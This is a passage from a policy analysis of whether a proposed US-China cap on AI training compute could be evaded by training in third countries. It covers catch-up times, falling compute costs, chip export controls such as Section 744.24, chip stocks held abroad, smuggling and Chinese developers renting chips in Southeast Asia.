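If each of Mistral's systems is one chip worth 2.5 H100s, Mistral has about 45,000 H100-equivalents and would need ten and a half months for the run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Sarvam would need nearly ten years on its allocation. SK Group could finish in about four months if it received all its chips and used them only for the run, but that seems unlikely because the conglomerate also has factories and a phone network to serve.

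### MIRI's "couple of years"

Scher and colleagues cite only one source for their two-year estimate, a set of charts on the Artificial Analysis website that they consulted in October 2025. The current version of the page, *AI Trends*, plots the best model from each country over time.

To turn such a chart into a catch-up time, one also has to assume how fast the followers would go once the leaders stopped. If a developer is $L$ months behind, and progresses at a fraction $r$ of the speed at which the leaders covered the same ground, it arrives after

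$$t = \frac{L}{r}$$

months. With a lag of 12 months, it would take a year at the leaders' old speed, two years at half that speed and four at a quarter. So MIRI's figure is about right if Mistral can go half as fast as OpenAI or Anthropic did. That is believable for a company with a working training team, but a chart of test scores can't establish it.

The two-year estimate also assumes that developers in third countries can get chips. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would deny chips to countries that don't join, so the estimate applies to a weaker agreement under which France and the UAE could keep buying from Nvidia.

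Money constrains Mistral more than it first appears. Renting enough chips for the $5 \times 10^{26}$ run for 90 days would cost about $950 million, excluding experiments and salaries. That is roughly half of Mistral's 2025 funding round. Mistral could not afford a run ten times larger without backing from a government or a very large investor.

Talent is probably less of a problem, because only a few hundred people do the critical work at the top companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head. But few of them will have managed a training run on tens of thousands of chips, and most people with that experience work at American and Chinese companies.

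Developers in third countries who caught up with the point where the leaders stopped would not yet have built superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long that would take from today's frontier. Even if those developers caught up in two years, the limit could still have delayed superintelligence, the outcome it was meant to prevent, by much longer.

### Starting from someone else's model

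The quickest way to close the gap is to download a better model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run it and train it further. If Mistral started from the open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, it would immediately gain eight points on version 4.3.2 of the index and save the cost of the original training. In April 2026, the best open-weight models were only three to six points behind the leading closed ones on an older version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

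Third-country developers already build on Chinese models. MBZUAI built an earlier model, K2 Think, on Alibaba's Qwen. In January 2026 the South Korean government dropped Naver from its contest to build a national model because Naver had used a component of Qwen.

A limit would stop the supply of better open models from China, but developers could keep using those already released. Some developers also publish enough for others to repeat their work, as MBZUAI did when it released K2 Horizon's training data, code and methods along with the weights. Access to a closed model is easier to withdraw. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Sakana, a Japanese company, claims to match one of Anthropic's best models with a system that uses American laboratories' models as interchangeable parts. If those laboratories cut Sakana off, the system would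 lose most of its capability.

### Staff and money

Engineers at a laboratory subject to the limit could no longer do the work many of them joined to do, and some would leave for countries where they could. They would bring experience that third-country developers lack, unless their governments stopped them from leaving or from helping those developers.

A few recent cases show that investors follow such people. Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which has offices in California and Tel Aviv and raised $2 billion in 2025 without a product. Both companies raised this money without a cap on their American rivals. Under a cap, a founder could promise investors a chance to overtake the leading developers, which hardly any start-up can do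 now.

A small share of American spending on computing clusters would transform a company like Mistral. The biggest American technology companies were expected to spend $670 billion on clusters in 2026. One per cent of that is more than three times Mistral's 2025 funding round, and enough to build a 130-megawatt site. But most of the money would probably not move abroad, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft would still need clusters to run existing models for customers, which a cap on training would not restrict.

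Customers might move sooner than investors. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, the American share of traffic fell from about 70% to 30% in a year, according to The Brussels Times. Cheap Chinese models took much of the lost share. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. If American models stopped improving, Mistral could also pitch its models to these businesses on quality, but only once they were as good as the American ones.

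### Why a fixed cap allows better models every year

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, a run at a cap of $C$ is worth as much after $t$ years as a run of

$$E(t) = C \times g^{t}$$

would be today. At the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues use, a run at the MIRI ceiling would match OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B after eighteen months, although the cap would have forbidden that model at first. After four years it would match a run of $8 \times 10^{25}$.

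The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, meaning that the compute needed fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. A cap would remain useful for much longer at the slow end of that range than at the fast end.

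| | 1.8 times a year | 3 times a year | 5.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a $10^{24}$ run after two years | $3 \times 10^{24}$ | $9 \times 10^{24}$ | $3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| After four years | $1 \times 10^{25}$ | $8 \times 10^{25}$ | $8 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Years until it matches $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 10.6 | 5.7 | 3.7 |

Newer estimates of the rate differ. Amodei guessed about fourfold a year in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual inventions and concluded that most of the past gain came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. They found that small models had improved much more slowly than the average suggested. If they are right, a low cap would remain effective for longer than the middle column implies.

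Recent small models suggest the opposite. Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored within a point of a model with 753 billion on the version of the index then in use. The saving in training FLOP was surely less than 28-fold, because training compute depends on more than parameter count, and a developer can train a small model on more text or on a larger model's answers. Epoch AI also finds that the best score on its own capabilities index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, as in the two years before. These models work through a problem at length before answering, so some of their ability comes from computation after training, which a training cap doesn't cover.

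The same trend means that a third-country developer, which has no cap to obey, needs fewer chips each year to reach the old frontier. If the compute required falls to a third each year, Mistral's 45,000 H100-equivalents would take 321 days now to train a model as capable as one trained with $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP today, 107 days in a year and 36 days in two years. This supports MIRI's two-year figure better than the chart MIRI cites, at least for a frontier of that size.

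### What would slow them down

The calculation assumes that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate after the leaders stop, but most of the improvements have come from the leaders. Their absence would slow a third-country developer only slightly at first, because it could still use everything published or leaked before the limit. The slowdown would be much greater once the developer had passed the point where the leaders stopped.

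How quickly American and Chinese ideas stopped reaching developers in third countries would depend on what the limit covered. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research as well as training. A limit on training compute alone would encourage research, because American and Chinese laboratories would look for ways to get more out of runs below the cap. Any methods they published would help a developer in Paris or Abu Dhabi, who could apply them to runs of any size.

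Copying may also matter less than the leaders think. Axios quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as saying that distillation (training a model on another model's answers) could not explain how good the Chinese model Kimi K3 was. But its developer, Moonshot AI, works among several strong Chinese competitors and a large pool of engineers, while Mistral has no comparable competitor nearby.

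Dependence on American hardware could also slow these developers. Mistral trained Large 4 on Nvidia chips, Sarvam uses H100s, and Cohere relies on CoreWeave to run its data centre. The US government could block further chip sales to them, and an American cloud company could end a contract. Taking back chips that a developer already owns would be much harder, and if the threefold trend holds, Mistral's current chips would be enough to match a $5 \times 10^{26}$ run within two years.

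## Blocking relocation through chip export controls

An advanced AI chip passes through companies in several countries before it reaches a data centre, and any of those countries' governments could stop it. A bilateral limit would oblige only the United States and China to try to do so. Nearly all large models outside China are trained on American-designed chips, so whether export controls could block relocation would depend largely on how far the US government can control a product that American companies mostly design but don't manufacture.

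### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs its chips in California and sends the designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits on silicon wafers. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC also relies on American and Japanese equipment and on Japanese chemicals.

Each processor then needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of fast memory chips that supply it with data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of this memory, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. TSMC or a specialist packaging company joins the processor and the memory into one unit. A manufacturer such as Foxconn builds these units into server racks and ships the racks to the data centre.

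The timings in the table are rough judgements.

| Step | Who could stop it | How soon a host state would run short |
|---|---|---|
| Design and sale | United States | At once, because Nvidia chooses its buyers |
| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands, Japan, United States | After years, because TSMC already has its machines |
| Manufacture | Taiwan | Within months |
| Memory | South Korea, United States | Within months |
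| Packaging and server assembly | Taiwan, Mexico and others | Within weeks |
| Delivery | The host state | At once |

A bilateral limit would not oblige Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands to stop any chip-related sales. They earn a great deal from these sales, and Japan and South Korea might want to host training themselves. The United States would therefore have to persuade them or use its own law to control what their companies ship.

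### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia never touches American soil. The United States claims authority over it through the foreign direct product rule, which treats some foreign-made goods as American for export purposes because American technology went into making them. For AI chips, BIS asks about

1. performance: whether the chip is powerful enough to count as advanced,
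2. origin: whether the manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or a plant with major equipment derived from them,
3. destination: whether the chip is going somewhere the rule covers.

BIS measures performance in total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly

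$$990 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800$$

Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more counts as advanced. Practically every such chip also meets the origin test, because no leading chip factory works without American equipment.

BIS widened the destination test to cover the whole world in January 2025 and kept that scope in its November 2026 rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS has therefore already claimed authority over the chips. It does not require a licence for every shipment, but it can require one for another country by adding that country to a list.

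A developer could try to avoid Nvidia by designing its own chip and ordering it from TSMC, but BIS rules cover this route too. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories and packaging companies to check whose chips they are making and to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The November rule also requires them to get a licence to ship certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if BIS has not approved or authorised the designer. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), this immediately affects designers in Israel, a close American partner, because only companies based in Taiwan or certain favoured countries can qualify as authorised.

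The foreign direct product rule has worked before. In 2020 the United States used a version of it to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC, which complied because it needed American machines and customers. But American officials have had to bargain with allies over the rule. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* used the same method to restrict foreign-made chipmaking equipment and put new controls on high-bandwidth memory. It exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which run their own controls. Those governments accepted restrictions aimed at China, but they might be less willing to help stop shipments to Britain or India, or to their own countries.

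### National caps under the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in the last days of the Biden administration, is the closest thing to a ready-made design for keeping large training runs out of third countries. It set no national cap on advanced chip sales to 18 close partners, including Britain, France, Norway, Japan, South Korea and Canada, and barred sales to China and other embargoed countries. Every other country, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Malaysia and Brazil, would have had an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s.

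In 90 days, at 40% of peak speed, that many chips could carry out

$$50{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 90 \times 86{,}400 \approx 1.55 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

A country that put its whole allowance in one building could finish the run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in nine and a half months, and a run at the MIRI ceiling in 14 hours. A run of $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP would take eight years, so the allowance would have been a barrier only to the very largest runs. To make the $5 \times 10^{26}$ run take two years, BIS would have had to set the allowance at about 20,000 H100s and keep lowering it as algorithms improved.

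The rule also offered several ways to exceed the allowance:

- A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these didn't count. That many chips could complete a run at the MIRI ceiling in 17 days.
- A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its allowance.
- An approved company based in a capped country could buy up to 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, twice what the $5 \times 10^{26}$ run needs.
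- Approved American cloud companies could build abroad without using up a country's allowance, within limits on where they put their chips.

Those limits required an American cloud company to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could place no more than a quarter outside the United States and the 18 partners, and no more than 7% in any one of those other countries. A company with 2.3 million H100-equivalents could still have put 160,000 of them in the UAE, enough for the whole run.

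The rule was designed to keep most of the world's AI computing power in the United States and friendly countries. It did not restrict what anyone trained there. A bilateral limit could use the rule's accounting, but it would have to drop the exceptions for approved companies and extend the caps to the 18 partners, which include six of the eleven hosts compared above.

Even the weaker version drew strong objections. Nvidia opposed it, and Microsoft warned that countries in the capped group would turn to Chinese suppliers. The rule gave some members of the European Union an allowance but not their neighbours. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would drop the rule. It argued that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged relations with other governments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

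The announcement came two days before companies had to start complying. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the formal repeal took another eighteen months, and its text states that the rule "has never been enforced". The Commerce Department had in effect ended a worldwide control with a press release. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, considered whether the law that lets Congress review new regulations applied to that action. If a bilateral limit relied on export controls, China would have good reason to ask for something harder to undo, such as an act of Congress.

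### The licence rule for five countries

BIS replaced the national caps with licence requirements for selected countries. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will end up in China. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

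Officials will judge licence applications one by one. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that they will consider how well a country's own export controls work and how closely it cooperates with BIS. An adviser to AI companies in Singapore, interviewed for CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, expected new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months, and said lenders will hold back if a developer can't tell them when its chips will arrive. Since delay costs a data centre more than most other setbacks, having to apply for a licence could deter a non-American operator even if BIS eventually granted it.

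The rule exempts buyers and users with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States from all these requirements, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, as HeadTopics' *US tightens AI chip export rules* notes. The exporter only has to send BIS a monthly report.

The table compares the two rules for the hosts discussed above. It omits BIS's separate restrictions on supplying and renting chips to Chinese companies, which apply everywhere.

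| Host | Diffusion Rule | Local buyer now | American buyer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Brazil | National cap | Licence | Monthly report |
| Saudi Arabia | National cap | Licence, normally granted | Licence, normally granted |
| UAE | National cap | Licence unless approved | Licence unless approved |
| India | National cap | Free | Free |
| Britain, Norway, France, Japan, South Korea, Canada | No cap | Free | Free |

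A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes a presumption of approval for licences to Saudi Arabia's country group and the UAE, so even in the Gulf the licence requirement does little to stop a buyer without Chinese ties.

The exemption makes sense for a rule meant to keep chips from China, but under a bilateral limit it would leave open the most important route to close. An American laboratory that wanted to train above the cap could ship its own chips to Johor, or rent them there from Microsoft, and BIS would learn of the shipment only from a monthly report. Beijing would presumably see the exemption as permission to cheat.

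BIS could adapt the rule without much new law. It would need to remove the exemption, add every plausible host to the list, and grant licences on condition that nobody uses the chips for training above the cap. It already attaches conditions on use to some licences. When it began to consider sales of certain chips to China in January 2026, it required buyers to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

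Each monthly report lists the products, their TPP, the quantity, the destination and the end user, according to Greenberg Traurig. Officials could also use these reports to keep a running total of new chips at American-owned sites in the five countries, and see which sites were becoming large enough for a forbidden training run.

Washington may yet restrict its own companies abroad for other reasons. Trump recently commented on possibly limiting American companies' overseas data centres, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear what policy might follow. Until Washington imposes such restrictions, the exemption will probably increase American companies' share of the Southeast Asian market, since Amazon and Google can get new chips without waiting for a licence. That would bring more foreign sites under American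 jurisdiction, which would help enforce a training limit only if Washington chose to use that jurisdiction.

### Chips already abroad

Export licensing can block future shipments but has no physical effect on chips that have already arrived. Nobody publishes a count of those chips, but two rough methods of estimating the number give similar answers.

The first estimate starts from the 99 large AI data centres in Epoch AI's data, which have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. A megawatt runs at least 500 H100s or, judging by OpenAI's site in Abilene, newer chips equivalent to about 1,250 H100s. The data centres therefore hold 8 to 20 million H100-equivalents. If a tenth of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States and China, as the shares quoted at the start suggest, third countries have between 800,000 and 2 million.

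The other method adds up the largest known holdings. Several of these figures are upper limits because they include orders that may not have been delivered.

| Holding | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 240,000 to 470,000 |
| Narvik, Norway | Up to 250,000 |
| G42 and Microsoft, UAE | Up to 95,000 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to 87,500 |
| Mistral, France | Up to 45,000 |
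| IndiaAI Mission | Up to 38,000 |
| Total | Roughly 750,000 to 1 million |

This leaves out Japan, South Korea and many smaller sites, so a stock of about a million H100-equivalents is a reasonable guess. These could carry out six runs of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP at once if their owners pooled them in the right places, though most are in use for other work.

A single company can hold a large part of such a stock. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). At about $31,000 per H100, the price used earlier, that would buy roughly 155,000 H100s, almost enough for the whole run. The actual number depends on which chips it bought and how much of the money was spent on servers.

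The stock would also grow while governments negotiated. Chinese AI companies tried to secure capacity at overseas data centres in the days before the November rule, according to a Reuters report cited by The Tech Portal. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reached data centres used by Chinese companies after the Commerce Department promised to replace the Diffusion Rule and before the new rule came out. Talks about a training limit would give many more buyers a reason to stock up. The United States could prevent some of this by freezing large shipments when the talks began.

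Wear and tear would not solve the problem quickly. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and the owners couldn't replace them, 81% would be left after two years. But if the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, reaching today's frontier would by then take a ninth as much compute, so the remaining chips would be about seven times as useful for that purpose as the full stock is now.

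American law claims some authority over installed chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that under the November rule, a chip already abroad can need fresh authorisation if its owner starts using it to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A bilateral limit could apply the same requirement to forbidden training. BIS can threaten to block the owner's next order, but it can't switch off the chips. That threat matters a great deal to a growing cloud company but very little to a laboratory that already has enough chips for one run.

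Export controls are therefore most useful against runs well beyond today's scale. No third-country site could carry out a run of $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in 90 days, and getting enough chips for one would take years of large deliveries. Controls would come too late to prevent a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and far too late to prevent one at the MIRI ceiling.

### Smuggling and ways to find chips

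If BIS stopped legal sales to a host state, a developer could try to smuggle chips in. Most known smuggling cases involve chips bound for China. The adviser interviewed by CNA said that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the past two years had passed through Southeast Asia. American officials are examining whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which the company denies.

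To supply the $5 \times 10^{26}$ run, smugglers would have to bring nearly 900 racks, each weighing more than a tonne, to one site with enough power and liquid cooling. By contrast, six racks like the one that turned up in Shanghai could complete a run at the MIRI ceiling in a month.

To trace chips, US authorities have reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, according to The Tech Portal. A tracker can show that a crate went to the wrong country, but not where someone moved the chips after unpacking them.

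The chip itself could report its location more reliably. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the time $t$ that the exchange takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur that fast can't be in Shanghai. Smugglers could disconnect a chip from the network, but its silence would be a reason to send an inspector.

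Location checks would help less against relocation than against smuggling. If Microsoft trained a forbidden model in Malaysia, its chips would be at the locations listed in its paperwork. The checks would still help officials count the chips at each site. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there will have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their electricity use. Comparing those disclosures with American export reports could reveal missing chips and sites large enough to need inspection.

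### Chips made in China

A developer that could no longer buy from Nvidia might turn to Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, and American officials could do little to stop it. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking US export controls, on the grounds that Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. The warning may deter a bank or a company with American customers, but a government laboratory with no such customers would have much less to fear.

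Only Beijing could reliably withhold these chips, and the MIRI draft would require it to do so. A simpler agreement that only capped training in the two countries would leave China free to sell them abroad. It might also increase the supply available for export, because Chinese developers that had stopped their largest training runs would need fewer chips.

So far, China has had few AI chips to export. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. Even if each had matched an H100, that output would have been enough for little more than one training run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. China can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, and its access to high-bandwidth memory is restricted, so its factories make fewer and weaker chips than TSMC. But Kessler's figure is more than a year old, and a long limit would give Chinese factories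 time to catch up, so any agreement meant to last a decade would need a clause on Chinese chip exports from the start.

### What Washington would have to give up

The United States treats chip sales as both a danger and a foreign-policy tool. In January 2026, it reopened the Chinese market to some chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval for the Nvidia H200, a faster successor to the H100, and similar chips. Total shipments of each product to China could be up to half of what American customers received.

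Limiting chip exports would mean giving up large sales, as the Gulf deals show. The UAE may buy 25 times as much computing power each year as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed it over three years. At Epoch AI's hardware prices, each year's purchases would cost about $30 billion. A national cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents would reduce that to about $1.2 billion over three years.

Nvidia would fight such a cap, as it fought the November rule. The administration is also divided over how to regulate overseas sales, as Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports. The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release. It is unusual for BIS to issue an export control rule written by others, which suggests that the Commerce Department was not the one pushing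 for tighter controls.

The usual argument for selling chips to third countries is that they will otherwise buy from China. Under a bilateral limit, that argument would be much weaker if China also agreed to withhold its chips. Each government could then restrict sales without losing customers to the other, and each could watch for the other's chips in third countries.

Washington could also keep most of the sales by restricting how chips are used instead of how many are sold. The great majority of chips in the UAE or Malaysia will run existing models for customers or train models well below any likely cap, and a training limit would allow both. Licences that prohibit training above the cap would let Nvidia keep selling to those buyers. But officials would then have to know what a data centre's users were doing with its chips, which export records do not show.

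## Training abroad by remote access, and the rules against it

A developer that rents chips abroad avoids most of the cost and delay of relocating. Chinese developers have trained models this way because they couldn't buy the best chips. American rules mostly allowed such rentals until November 2026.

### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

The October 2023 rule stopped exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries for Chinese companies, but it was unclear about whether it covered a data centre in Malaysia that kept the chips and rented time on them to a Chinese customer. Many companies assumed it didn't cover this. National Law Review reports that demand then fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of American AI chips.

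The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives, which held the data for training a model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there. In November 2025 the Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300) to Indonesia, where the telecoms company Indosat had bought them for a Shanghai company, INF Tech, to use.

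The largest Chinese developers did the same. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips at home. In March 2026 the Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia through a regional cloud company, Aolani Cloud.

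The table shows how much computation each of these groups of chips could do in 90 days at 40% of peak speed, assuming eight chips per server and counting each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s.

| Case | Chips | Training possible in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Chinese company, Malaysia, 2025 | About 2,400 | $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
| INF Tech, Indonesia, 2025 | About 2,300 | $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
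| ByteDance, Malaysia, planned in 2026 | About 36,000 | $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP |

All three could have exceeded the MIRI ceiling. ByteDance's chips would take a little over five months to complete the example run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP above.

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose purchases might amount to 155,000 H100s, could have hosted that run almost by itself. If Chinese customers used its chips in Malaysia over a network, they were probably within the rules as most companies then read them. But sending the chips to China, which American officials suspect happened and the company denies, would have been smuggling.

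### Moonshot and Kimi K3

The most disputed case involves Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer that unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips. He added that it had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", and said that this broke American export rules. He published no evidence, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*. On 23 July *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reported that the company had not publicly responded.

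Bloomberg then reported that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, one of Moonshot's largest investors. Several of Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but didn't deny the arrangement, and it wouldn't say which chips were involved. Nobody has established where the cluster is, according to The Next Web, which relayed the report. Chinese cloud companies have sometimes leased restricted chips overseas from foreign owners and then rented them to customers in China.

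So Kimi K3 may have been trained abroad, but this has not been documented. The Thai chips and the Alibaba cluster are separate matters. A person familiar with Moonshot told Bloomberg that the company could get Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, but didn't specify whether it rented or bought them. Renting was generally legal at the time and buying was not, so the White House's legal charge depends on which Moonshot did, which remains unknown.

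In a later report, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, Stan (2026) relays Bloomberg's account of a contract for 32 B300 servers in China. The United States bars the sale of B300s to Chinese companies. Moonshot disputes the documents.

If the Alibaba cluster did use H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, it could perform $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 90 days. That is 60 times the MIRI ceiling but only an eighth of the larger run. A developer with a model near the frontier may therefore need much less compute than the biggest American runs use, and 20,000 chips are much easier to find abroad than 160,000.

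### How far these cases apply to a cap

The rentals show that training abroad by remote access is practical. Chinese engineers can direct a large job in another country, cloud companies will buy hardware to serve a Chinese customer, and host states have generally welcomed the investment. A developer that already has such a contract could start a forbidden training run within days.

These cases are much weaker evidence of how developers would respond to a cap, because the companies were short of chips, not escaping a limit on training. Beijing had no reason to object, since every chip ByteDance used in Malaysia made up for one it couldn't buy at home. Under a bilateral limit, the same contract would put ByteDance in breach of a commitment China had made.

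A cap would also free up chips in China, so Chinese developers would have less need to rent chips abroad for permitted work. Any large rentals that continued would look more suspicious than they do today.

American developers can buy as many chips at home as their suppliers can deliver, so they have mostly gone abroad for power, local customers or foreign investors' money. Nobody has seen how they would behave if their government forbade the largest training runs, and the Chinese cases are poor evidence about it. Those cases do show that, when the law allows it, cloud companies will accept developers who want to train abroad by remote access.

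### How Section 744.24 works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to the Chinese rentals with Section 744.24 of its export regulations, which took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026), the aim is to bring the rules on remote use into line with those on physical shipment.

The section restricts the supply of advanced chips to some data centres but does not ban renting as such. Anyone who exports such a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that it is going to a data centre that gives, or will give, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or about two dozen other places. Most of these places are under an American arms embargo. BIS calculates the computing power by adding up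 the TPP of all the chips the company can use. The threshold is less than half the amount the abandoned Diffusion Rule let a customer buy each year without a licence.

BIS applies its headquarters test to the user, so a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance counts as Chinese. A company whose Chinese founders have moved it to Singapore under new owners probably does not count as Chinese. BIS foresaw this and requires checks on direct and indirect ownership to catch what it calls "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

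Indirect use counts as well. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain, a data centre's customer may come from an unrestricted country and still bring the rule into play if it

- trains models for a Chinese company,
- takes part in training them,
- provides models to a Chinese company.

The last of these is so broad that, read literally, it could apply to a data centre in Norway that rents chips to a French developer with a customer in Shanghai.

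The 12 million TPP can be in one building or spread across "linked data centers", sites whose physical or digital connection lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A cloud company therefore can't avoid the rule by giving a Chinese customer 500 H100s in each of three connected sites.

Sellers must find out who will use the chips. Nvidia, or a company that builds servers with its chips, must obtain the data centre's records of customer checks and be able to show them to BIS. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of such use, so a seller can't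 protect itself by not asking.

The rule applies to chips already abroad because BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a transfer within the country, even if the chip stays in the same rack with the same owner. Whoever has the chip must comply, including an owner that played no part in importing it. From now on, a seller that ships without a licence must warn the recipient in writing.

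The rule gave data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on this scale 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. An application alone isn't enough. Those that continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This part of the rule doesn't define a "significant" volume of computing power, though BIS seems to mean the 12 million TPP.

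American cloud companies get no exemption. The accompanying licence rule lets them import chips freely into five countries, but Microsoft would still need permission to rent 800 H100s in Johor to ByteDance. There is an exception for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops and social media companies. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is and how much computing power it gets. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this exception, because it says data centres running such systems will need a licence after 90 days.

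Section 744.24 does not cover data centres in the United States. It would not apply to a Chinese company that rented a thousand H100s in Texas, because those chips never left the country.

### What 12 million TPP can train

A data centre needs 758 H100s to cross the threshold. National Law Review puts the equivalent for newer hardware at 334 B200s, 223 B300s or four racks of GB300s. If each of the 32 servers in the disputed Moonshot contract held eight B300s, they would total about 13.8 million TPP, slightly above the threshold that BIS announced a few days later.

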